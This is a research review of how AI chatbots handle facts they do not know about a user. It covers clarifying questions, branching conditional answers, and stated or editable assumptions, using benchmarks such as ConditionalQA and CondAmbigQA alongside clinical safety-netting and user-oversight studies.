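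So advice based on an interview can improve people's decisions. But the participants didn't have to answer Ada's questions themselves, because the researchers had entered the symptoms beforehand and showed them only the final result. Ada may also have done better because its advice was more accurate or easier to follow. In separate interviews, some people who used one of the two systems said too much information overwhelmed them.

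Other research leaves the same gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, covers ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. The evidence came mainly from what people said they thought or did, and the studies of trust in medical advice relied largely on what people intended to do. A completed Chinese trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, measures people's care decisions. But it compares AI with an ordinary web search, so it won't isolate the effect of asking questions either.

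Clarifying questions could make some decisions worse if they led people to check the final advice less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a 180-person experiment described in a later section, examines how such questions affect people's scrutiny of answers.

A direct test would not need to be very large. Researchers could give two groups the same model and layout, let the model ask questions in only one group, and record which level of care each person chose. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct choices from 43% to 53%, they would need about 390 people in each group. They would also have to count everyone who left before getting an answer.

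## Branching answers: tests of models and of readers

A branching answer helps only if the model includes the user's case and the user finds it. Researchers have used several question sets to test whether models include the user's case. The closest evidence on whether users find it comes from patients who received conditional advice from clinicians.

### Building a branching answer

The model first has to find the facts that change the advice. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict test for such facts in medicine. A condition passes if one answer is right in typical cases and another is right for patients with the condition. The condition itself must cause the difference, so that removing it brings back the usual answer. For example, doxycycline is the usual antibiotic for adults with Lyme disease,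 but a pregnant patient should take amoxicillin. Pregnancy therefore passes the test, but which leg the tick bit does not, because the treatment is the same for either leg.

The model then lists the possible values of each fact and merges those that lead to the same advice. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had models write follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. They wanted each set to be realistic, complete and diverse, with every answer calling for a different reply.

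An example in *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) shows how merging works. Ann's husband has died, and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment, a British government benefit. In a simplified version of the rules, the answer depends on three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight cases.

| Qualifying relationship to the dead person | Funeral in the UK | Another close relative in work | Cases | Reply |
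|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Perhaps not |
| Yes | No | Either | 2 | No |
| No | Either | Either | 4 | No |

Six of the eight cases get a plain "no", so three replies are enough. Ann has mentioned that the dead man was her husband, which settles the first fact, so the model can write: "If the funeral is outside the UK, no. If it is in the UK but another close relative of your husband is in work, you might not get the payment. Otherwise, yes."

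Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases. Malaviya and colleagues' models produced about nine follow-up questions per query, and nine such facts would make 512 cases. For a five-day trip to Switzerland, they list three budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of company. Merging similar cases doesn't always reduce the number, and most of these 48 combinations deserve a different itinerary. A first pumpkin pie is easier. Five diets, three batch sizes and three amounts of time make 45 combinations, but one recipe with a few notes could cover most of them, because a larger batch mainly changes the quantities and a vegan diet mainly changes the ingredients.

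The best order for the branches depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If a wrong choice would do little harm, the most likely case can come first, so that most people have less to read. But people may stop reading when they find an answer they like. Ann might order an expensive funeral after reading "yes", so her answer should begin with the exceptions. Exceptions should also come first when the most likely branch contains a drug dose.

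Readers also have to be able to judge whether each condition applies. The government page helps by giving examples of a "close relative", such as a sibling or parent. "In work" is less clear, because Ann may not know whether her brother-in-law's Saturday job counts.

### Early tests of conditional answers

*ASQA* (2022) tests whether one long answer can cover every meaning of an ambiguous question. According to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023), the ASQA dataset has 4,353 training questions and 948 development questions, with an average of 3.4 short answers each. The long answers average 65 words.

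To score a model's answer, a reading program searches it for the answer to each specific version of the question. The final score is the square root of the product of the program's success (coverage) and the answer's similarity to a human-written one, so an answer that scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.4 for similarity gets 0.6. The program simulates a reader, but unlike a person, it reads every word and is always given the specific version of the question.

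Sun and colleagues' test, which used 652 pages about British public policy, is closer to personal advice. UK residents wrote scenarios and questions after seeing only a page's headings and first subsection, so they often left out details that mattered. Other workers then read the whole page and recorded each possible answer and the conditions under which it applied.

Each answer earns credit in proportion to how well the model identifies the conditions under which it holds. A model that tells Ann "yes" without mentioning where the funeral takes place gets no credit for that answer. Extra answers also lower the score, so giving three when only two are possible multiplies it by 0.61.

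The best model in 2021 answered 64.9% of yes-or-no questions correctly, barely more than the 62.2% it would have got by always saying "yes". When the scoring also covered the conditions attached to answers, the best score was 49.1%, which models achieved by never stating any conditions. A model that does this still gets full marks for a correct answer when no conditions apply, and the models chose conditions so poorly that trying to state them lowered their scores overall.

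Models got better at answering questions before they got better at stating the conditions under which their answers hold. On the leaderboard in Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov's *What is ConditionalQA?*, a system from May 2022 scored 51.6 out of 100 for its answers to conditional questions, but only 12.5 when it also had to give the right conditions.

*Chain of Condition* (2024) formally defines the task as giving an answer together with every condition the user has not mentioned. This is difficult partly because the conditions are often scattered across a long document, as Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *KGCaRe*. Their system extracts rules, exceptions and alternatives from the document, links them in a graph, and then searches both the graph and the original text. With GPT-4o and three other older models, it did better than the methods they compared it with.

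### CondAmbigQA

In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) test whether models can state the conditions under which each answer to an ambiguous question is correct. They selected 2,000 ambiguous questions from a version of the ASQA collection and attached passages from Wikipedia. One question asks when the United States left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if leaving means suspending convertibility at home, 1968 if it means dropping the legal requirement for gold reserves, and 1971 if it means ending international convertibility.

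GPT-4o drafted the reference conditions, answers and citations, and people reviewed them. They accepted 40% of the drafts unchanged and 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

The tested models had to produce the same three elements from the question and passages. Another model scored their conditions and answers against the reference from 0 to 1. The combined score included penalties for too many or too few answers, with a special penalty for giving only one. The table shows the scores for conditions and then for answers in three versions of the test.

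| Model | Conditions | Answers, no conditions | Answers, model's own conditions | Answers, reference conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-plus | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Every model's answers scored higher when it wrote the conditions first, but this doesn't prove that the models reasoned better. The reference contains several answers, so a model that gives only one will score poorly even if that answer is correct, and looking for conditions prompts it to give more. GPT-4o's lead is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o helped write the reference. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

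In the first version of the study, Li and colleagues report the conditions that models gave for the question "Where is the TV show *The Ranch* located?" Gemma 2 gave "Definition of Ranching", which no reader could use to choose an answer. GPT-4o separated the setting from the filming locations, which is the choice a reader needs to make. The reference conditions also named the fictional town in Colorado and the studio in California. Supplying conditions like these gives away much of the answer, which probably explains part of the gain in the last column.

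The reference averaged 1.91 answers per question, so the typical question needed only about two branches. GPT-4o averaged 1.74 answers, 0.17 fewer than the reference, while GLM4-plus gave about one more than the reference.

### Newer tests, and branches the model does not know

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the same questions in the REVOIR experiments, but treated each condition as the hidden intention of a simulated user. The test was then to satisfy one user rather than cover every answer.

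A model can write branches only for cases it knows about. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" One model may know both films and another only one. The paper's method estimates what a model knows by starting with a possible answer, having the model write a clarified question that fits it, and checking whether answering that question produces the original answer.

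In medical advice, overlooking a condition is most dangerous when the answer ends "if none of this applies, go ahead". A patient with that condition will reasonably think this branch fits and follow it.

Even when a patient states the condition, models may not apply it. Parekh and colleagues tested this with CondMedQA, 100 medical questions that each mention a condition affecting the usual answer. GPT-5.2 matched the expected answer exactly on 22% of the questions when it had no documents and on 44% when it had relevant ones. Some of the answers marked wrong probably differed only in wording, since the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 30% without documents.

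Their own system attaches conditions to each medical fact and blocks facts that conflict with what the patient has said. With GPT-5.2 it scored 82%, compared with 57% with the blocking turned off. However, it lets a fact through if the patient has not mentioned the condition. Someone who asks about Lyme disease without mentioning her pregnancy could still get doxycycline, which is a silent default. The system already labels each condition as met, not met or unknown, so developers could use the unknown ones to write branches.

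Experts may also disagree about what a branch should recommend. Three annotators with medical expertise reviewed 30 of the questions, and all three agreed on the answer's accuracy for only two-thirds of them.

### Judging a reply without knowing the user

A person who rates a branching answer without knowing whom it is for can't tell which branch matters. Malaviya and colleagues studied this with 1,881 queries that three models all classified as needing more context. One was "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers gave the models, the judges or both invented facts about the user.

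Without these facts, human judges preferred GPT-4o's reply in 40% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 49%. When both the models and the judges had the facts, GPT-4o led by 53% to 33%. When only the judges had them, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. People's preferences therefore reversed mainly because GPT-4o adapted its replies better, not because the facts changed how they saw the original replies. Giving AI judges the facts did reverse their preference between the original replies, from a 53%–39% lead for Gemini to a 54%–46% lead for GPT-4o. Each human comparison used only 100 queries.

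The method can also show which groups need a separate branch. An AI judge rated GPT-4o's ordinary replies as more suitable for people in Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's ratings (0.28 to 0.65), so these differences between groups are a reason to check more closely, but not firm evidence of bias.

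### What patients do with conditional advice

Safety-netting is clinical advice on which changes should make a patient seek further help, and how soon. "If it isn't better in two weeks, come back" is a branch that the patient may need to follow later. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of 96 calls between patients and GPs in south-west England and found 93 pieces of such advice in 58 of the calls.

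Most of the advice was short. The GP named only one condition in 64.5% of instances and paired a condition with an action in 93.5%. But in 35.5% the GP gave only general conditions, such as "if it gets worse", and in 64.5% the GP gave no time limit for acting. In about a quarter of instances, the patient resisted the advice or didn't go along with it. One patient said they would try to sort the problem out themselves.

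A later questionnaire asked patients whether the clinician had told them what to do if the problem didn't improve or got worse. Of 55 patients who had received safety-netting advice, 38 (69.1%) said yes, but so did 13 of the 35 patients (37.1%) whose recordings contained no such advice. Some patients may have been guessing or remembering another appointment. The question didn't test whether patients remembered which symptoms to watch for, and the study didn't measure whether they acted on them.

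Results from emergency departments are worse. *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a meta-analysis by Hoek and colleagues in which 47% of patients correctly recalled spoken instructions. It also cites a study by Engel and colleagues in which 79% of patients did not fully understand when to return.

The same paper describes a survey in which about 100 patients rated their own understanding, and only 4% to 8% reported poor understanding in each of four areas. These were different patients, so their instructions may have been clearer. But people can believe they have understood when they haven't, so a chatbot user's "yes, that's clear" is weak evidence that they picked the right branch.

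The wording of advice affects whether people act on it. *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult*, an interview study of 20 British patients, found that vague or passive advice could seem dismissive and make patients slower to return. Yet clinicians have little research to guide their wording, according to *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022).

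Simpler text may help. *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* describes a hospital whose instructions for trauma patients were at least four grades above the recommended reading level. After staff shortened the sentences and added bullet points and subheadings, readmissions and calls from discharged patients fell, although other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

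Clinicians can also ask patients to repeat the advice in their own words, a technique called teach-back. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* found that teach-back improved recall and comprehension and took less than two minutes on average. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, patients, carers and clinicians in Sweden also chose teach-back when they designed ways to improve safety-netting.

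### How far this applies to AI answers

The 47% recall rate is probably too low an estimate for a written answer about something the user can check now. Someone deciding whether to take ibuprofen can reread the branches instead of remembering them. Emergency patients may also be in pain, and clinicians often rush. *Video clips for patient comprehension of atrial fibrillation and deep vein thrombosis* cites a study in which staff took 76 seconds to explain discharge information, and notes that written instructions can improve recall.

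The recall problem matters more when a chatbot warns about symptoms that may appear later. A user told to seek help if their legs go numb may have closed the chat days before the numbness starts.

Chatbot users also face some difficulties that patients don't. A GP has already questioned the patient and can usually choose one or two relevant conditions. A model answering a one-sentence message knows almost nothing about the user, so its list will often be longer. Users may also skim the list, as they did in Google's interviews, where they missed the assistant's questions in long replies.

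None of these studies measured how often readers choose the branch that fits them, which is what matters most for a branching answer. In the expected-loss example, readers had to choose correctly 93% of the time for branching to match asking, but the recall figures can't be used to estimate how often they do. Researchers could measure this by giving people a set of personal facts and a branching answer, then recording what they decide to do.

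A chatbot could use teach-back by ending its answer with "Which of these applies to you, and what will you do?" The user's reply would reveal some mistakes before they cause harm. But the question would add another turn and ask users to disclose the missing fact, so branching would lose two of its main advantages.

### When to branch

Branching works best when there are only two or three different replies and the reader can easily tell which one applies, as Ann can because she knows where the funeral will be. It also suits facts that people may not want to type into a chatbot, such as a pregnancy or heavy drinking, and answers that several people will read, such as advice for a family.

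Branching works badly when readers can't tell which branch applies to them, as with undiagnosed kidney disease. It is also a poor choice when choosing the wrong branch could cause serious harm and a short question would prevent it. In cases like the pelvic pain example, each finding determines what to ask or examine next, so a complete set of branches would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one patient.

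When there are too many cases, the model can ask about some facts and branch on the rest. For the Swiss holiday, asking about budget and travel companions would reduce the 48 combinations to four, one for each kind of activity. The model could then outline all four trips, and the user could choose one without deciding beforehand what they wanted to do.

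## Experiments on whether people read and correct assumptions

A stated assumption protects a reader it does not fit only if the reader sees it, recognises that it is false, acts on that, and then gets a better result. The correction rate covers the first three steps. No known experiment directly measures this rate for the case that matters most here, a written answer containing a false assumption about the reader's own circumstances, but several experiments measure some of the steps in other settings.

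People can miss an agent's assumption, or notice it and still fail to correct the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and logs its steps. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

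The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to carry out the request. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

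The agent's assumption about residency also changed from one website to another. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. On the aquarium's site, where users must tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. A user who had checked the assumption on one site would have had no reason to expect a different one on another site.

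### How often people correct a visible mistake

*Who's That Player?* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often people correct assumptions. It describes a system for people who watch reconstructed football matches in a headset and ask questions aloud. In a preliminary study with five viewers, 149 of 215 spoken questions were ambiguous. Of these, 66 left open which statistic the viewer wanted, and 56 left open which player, team or event they meant. The rest were unclear about the time or the place on the pitch.

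The system shows how it has interpreted a question, for example by marking the player it has picked. Sixteen people used both this system and a version that only spoke. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the system choose a plausible but less likely meaning. When the display showed this wrong interpretation, participants corrected it in only 38% of trials.

In the worked example with invented losses, a correction rate of 0.38 gives a stated assumption an expected loss of about 1.42. That is lower than the silent default's loss of 2 but higher than the loss of 1 from asking. The correction rate would have to reach 0.61 for stating the assumption to do as well as asking.

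The rate for a written medical answer could be higher than 38%, because someone reading about a painkiller has more time and more at stake than football viewers, who have to follow the play while they check the display. Some viewers may also have been content with the plausible meaning the system chose. But the rate could also be lower. The viewers knew which player they had asked about and could easily see a marker on the wrong one, while a reader who takes apixaban may not know that it is a blood thinner, and so may not notice a wrong assumption about blood thinners.

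Lee and colleagues think participants left mistakes uncorrected mainly because correcting the system took effort. Participants often let a mistake stand when correcting it meant putting their meaning into precise words, and how often they did this varied with the type of ambiguity. The display did make the system's assumptions easier to inspect on most measures. Still, when a participant did not correct a mistake, it is unclear whether they missed it or saw it and let it go.

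### Listing an agent's assumptions

After the aquarium study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. The first was a flowchart of its steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, called Specification, had a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, for example that someone buying a museum membership would not bring guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these prototypes to judge whether the agent had done its tasks correctly.

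| Prototype | Correct judgements, wrong outputs | Correct judgements, all outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The Specification prototype did best but took the longest. Each prototype had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain part of Specification's lead. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Participants who accepted a wrong output often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants accepted the most errors with the flowchart, which focuses on process.

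In the final experiment, a new display showed the requirements and assumptions next to the agent's log, with links to the relevant parts. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the outputs were wrong.

The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by the spread of about 1.35 gives 0.88, which the correction lowers to about 0.85.

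| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, so the gain seems to come from rejecting two fewer correct outputs.

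With so few people, the true effects could be very different. The interval for time includes no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence comparison rests on 11 missed errors with each display, some of them from the same people. The result justifies testing whether such displays create false confidence, but it does not establish that they do.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the assumptions, because the new display added requirements, highlights, links and a short summary too. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether the agent had met it, and if the log wrongly recorded success, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. To find the effect of the assumptions, they would have to compare the same display with and without them.

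Even that comparison would not give a correction rate, because participants were checking answers to somebody else's questions and had few personal facts to compare with the assumptions. Three participants disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them for their own use, but the display did not let them. One of these three still accepted an output partly because its assumptions made sense, though an assumption that makes sense for most people can be false for a particular reader.

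### What people check after answering questions

An assistant may ask about some facts and assume others, so it matters whether a question changes how carefully people read the rest of the answer. *Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a stated requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

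Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed their choices. The others got an answer straight away, based on randomly chosen preferences. Everyone judged three answers of about 200 words, two of which broke one requirement. The list of requirements stayed on screen beside the answer.

| Result | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
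| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers whose flaw the participant named | 38% | 30% |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the flaw. Acceptance rose about as much for correct answers as for flawed ones, so the questions made people more accepting in general but did not clearly make them worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of the increase was a real benefit. The assistant already had people's preferences, so requests for a different option fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

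After being asked questions, participants accepted 60% of answers with a flaw in a part that a question had covered and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere, which is close to the 39% in the group that got no questions. In one flawed answer, the assistant recommended a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations. People may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, as grounding theory suggests, or the paragraph may have looked right to them because it matched their own choice.

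At the end, the researchers explained each planted flaw and asked participants whether they had noticed it. The replies help distinguish participants who missed a flaw from those who noticed it but didn't act on it.

| What participants reported | Number of flawed answers | Kept the flawed paragraph | Named the flaw when asking for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the flaw | 162 | 24% | 72% |
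| Suspected that something was wrong | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

Participants kept about 220 flawed paragraphs, and in about 180 of these cases they had not noticed the flaw. Failing to notice flaws was a much bigger problem than failing to act on them, although nearly a quarter of the people who noticed a flaw still kept the paragraph. Some may have claimed to have noticed a flaw only because they had just heard the explanation, which would overstate how often people noticed flaws.

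Lee and colleagues put more weight on the effort of correcting. Both findings may be right for their own settings. A marker on the wrong player is easy to spot but hard to correct aloud during a match, while a delivery time in the middle of a paragraph is easy to miss. A sentence about blood thinners in an answer about back pain is more like the delivery time, since readers could easily miss it.

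### From broken requirements to missing facts

Participants in *Is That Clear?* had each requirement in front of them and instructions to check the answer against it, so the planted errors were not false assumptions about missing facts. Someone with an old ulcer has no such list and may not know that ulcers matter, which should make an unstated assumption about ulcers harder to catch. A stated assumption differs from both because it names the fact the reader needs to check. The acceptance rates therefore cannot be converted into the rate at which people correct false assumptions.

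Clarifying questions can still be useful despite these results. The assistant always used the replies correctly, and a question that obtains the missing fact removes the need for an assumption. The risk arises when a model asks about one decisive fact and assumes another. If it asks about blood thinners and then writes "assuming you have never had an ulcer", the user may think the model has already covered their medical history. Asking about all the decisive facts on a topic in one message would avoid this.

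### Noticing errors and omissions

People find some kinds of error much harder to detect than others. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each judged one answer that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its own linked source. Six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. Participants could check the requirement by glancing at the list, but they had to open the source to check the fact.

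In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues asked 96 online workers to rate answers, some of which contained planted factual errors. One answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain for its Malbec, a wine that the region does not produce. Neither the errors nor removing an answer's source meaningfully affected how accurate workers thought the answers were.

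Another 27 workers rated answers to broad questions, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. They rated one-sided answers lower for diversity and balance. So people can notice an omission, at least when a researcher asks about it and the topic obviously has another side. Neither condition holds for someone reading an answer that gives a dose of ibuprofen, because the answer doesn't look one-sided and nobody asks the reader whether a warning is missing.

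Users of ordinary chatbots usually have to correct a false assumption in a follow-up message. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) show in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the rest of an answer can easily discourage users from sending one. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with right and wrong answers from a fictional AI model. The answers included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

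Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a wrong answer without sources cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28% and raised agreement with the answer from 78% to 83%. Adding sources without an explanation lowered agreement from 78% to 68%, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. People may therefore correct a false assumption less often in a long, convincing answer than in a short one, but this is only a plausible extension of the result because the study did not test assumptions.

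The experiment also included a few wrong answers that contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradiction helped some readers, but most accepted the answer despite the evidence against it in the text. Readers of a stated assumption also have to connect a detail in the text with the advice, though checking "you take no blood thinner" against their own medicines is easier than working out a fraction.

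General caveats, which don't name a fact to check, have mixed effects. *Is That Clear?* cites earlier work in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people rely less on AI answers. But according to Kim and colleagues, only some ways of communicating uncertainty help people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

### Assumptions that users can edit

Like a default in a form, an editable assumption stays in place unless the user changes it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared a chat tool with two tools that let users edit the AI's assumptions directly. All three tools listed the assumptions, but chat users had to send a follow-up message to change them. The Stepwise tool showed a few editable assumptions at each step, and the Phasewise tool listed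 them for the whole task at the start.

Eighteen people with experience in data analysis each did two tasks with every tool. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always failed without help. For example, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands when asked for the company's top products. Participants knew that they were responsible for finding such mistakes.

Participants still declared the work finished in 31 of 108 tasks when a mistake remained. The researchers then had to give hints, 13 with the chat tool, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. Fewer hints were needed with the two tools that let people edit assumptions, but differences this large would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.606). Completion times did not differ significantly either. However, participants felt more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise and found it easier to step in when the AI went wrong.

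These results are mostly about acting on a mistake, and they leave the other steps uncertain. When participants missed a mistake, they may have read past it in the list of assumptions, or the AI may never have listed it. The editable tools also let people change the code and ask side questions, so the edit button was not the only difference.

One participant said they were more critical of assumptions they could change, and with the fixed list would "just go with it". If others react the same way, an edit button could prompt people to ask whether an assumption is true, as well as making it easier to change.

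Fear of losing good work also discourages people from correcting assumptions. Some participants avoided editing an early assumption because the tool would regenerate everything after it and discard their later changes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that many users of an ordinary spreadsheet agent did not want to send a correction in case the agent redid all its work and broke the spreadsheet. They felt more in control with PISTA, an agent that let them change a single step. The risk of losing work is small for a short answer about ibuprofen but larger for a long report.

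Another approach is to turn the assumptions into questions. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a programming assistant that does this. It shows up to five yes-or-no questions at a time, because pilot users felt overwhelmed by more and sat idle with fewer. The assistant keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests to check that the code follows each one.

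In one invented example, a conference organiser wants to control who can see the details of submitted papers. The assistant asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and the question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. If the first decision had been one line in a long plan, he might have approved the plan without thinking about the second. A stated assumption about blood thinners could also remind someone of another medicine, but a question is more likely to, because it calls for a reply.

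Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent. With Aporia, their understanding of the program matched the finished code more closely. This is better evidence than people saying they felt in control, because it compares what they believed with what the code did. But the result reflects the whole way of working with Aporia, including the questions, the list and the tests, and it doesn't show how many false assumptions people corrected.

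Records of ordinary use don't give that number either. In a preliminary study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 36 of 301 messages to ChatGPT corrected an assumption, but the study didn't count the false assumptions that users let pass. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real programming sessions, but it also covers only the problems that developers corrected and leaves out those they silently worked around.

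### Position, wording and controls

None of these experiments changed only the position or only the wording of an assumption, so how either affects the correction rate is unknown. The evidence on position is only suggestive. Users of Google's Wayfinding AI overlooked questions in long replies. In the prototype study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant wanted the assumptions to be more visible, and another suggested putting the most important ones first. It seems sensible to put an assumption about blood thinners before the dose.

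Wording could affect whether readers recognize that an assumption is wrong. For example, the assumption could name common blood thinners so that readers can check the names against the box in their cupboard. An edit control could make it easier to correct the assumption, but there is much stronger evidence on how people feel about such controls than on what they achieve with them.

Researchers could test all three by recruiting people whose medicines and medical history they already know, then showing them answers with different versions of an assumption. They would record whether each person could say what the answer assumed, thought it was true of them and corrected it, and what the person then decided to do. If the assumption was false for about 100 people per version, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction rate from 38% to 58%. It would also need people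 for whom the assumption was true, because a version that made everyone object would have a high correction rate but waste most users' time.
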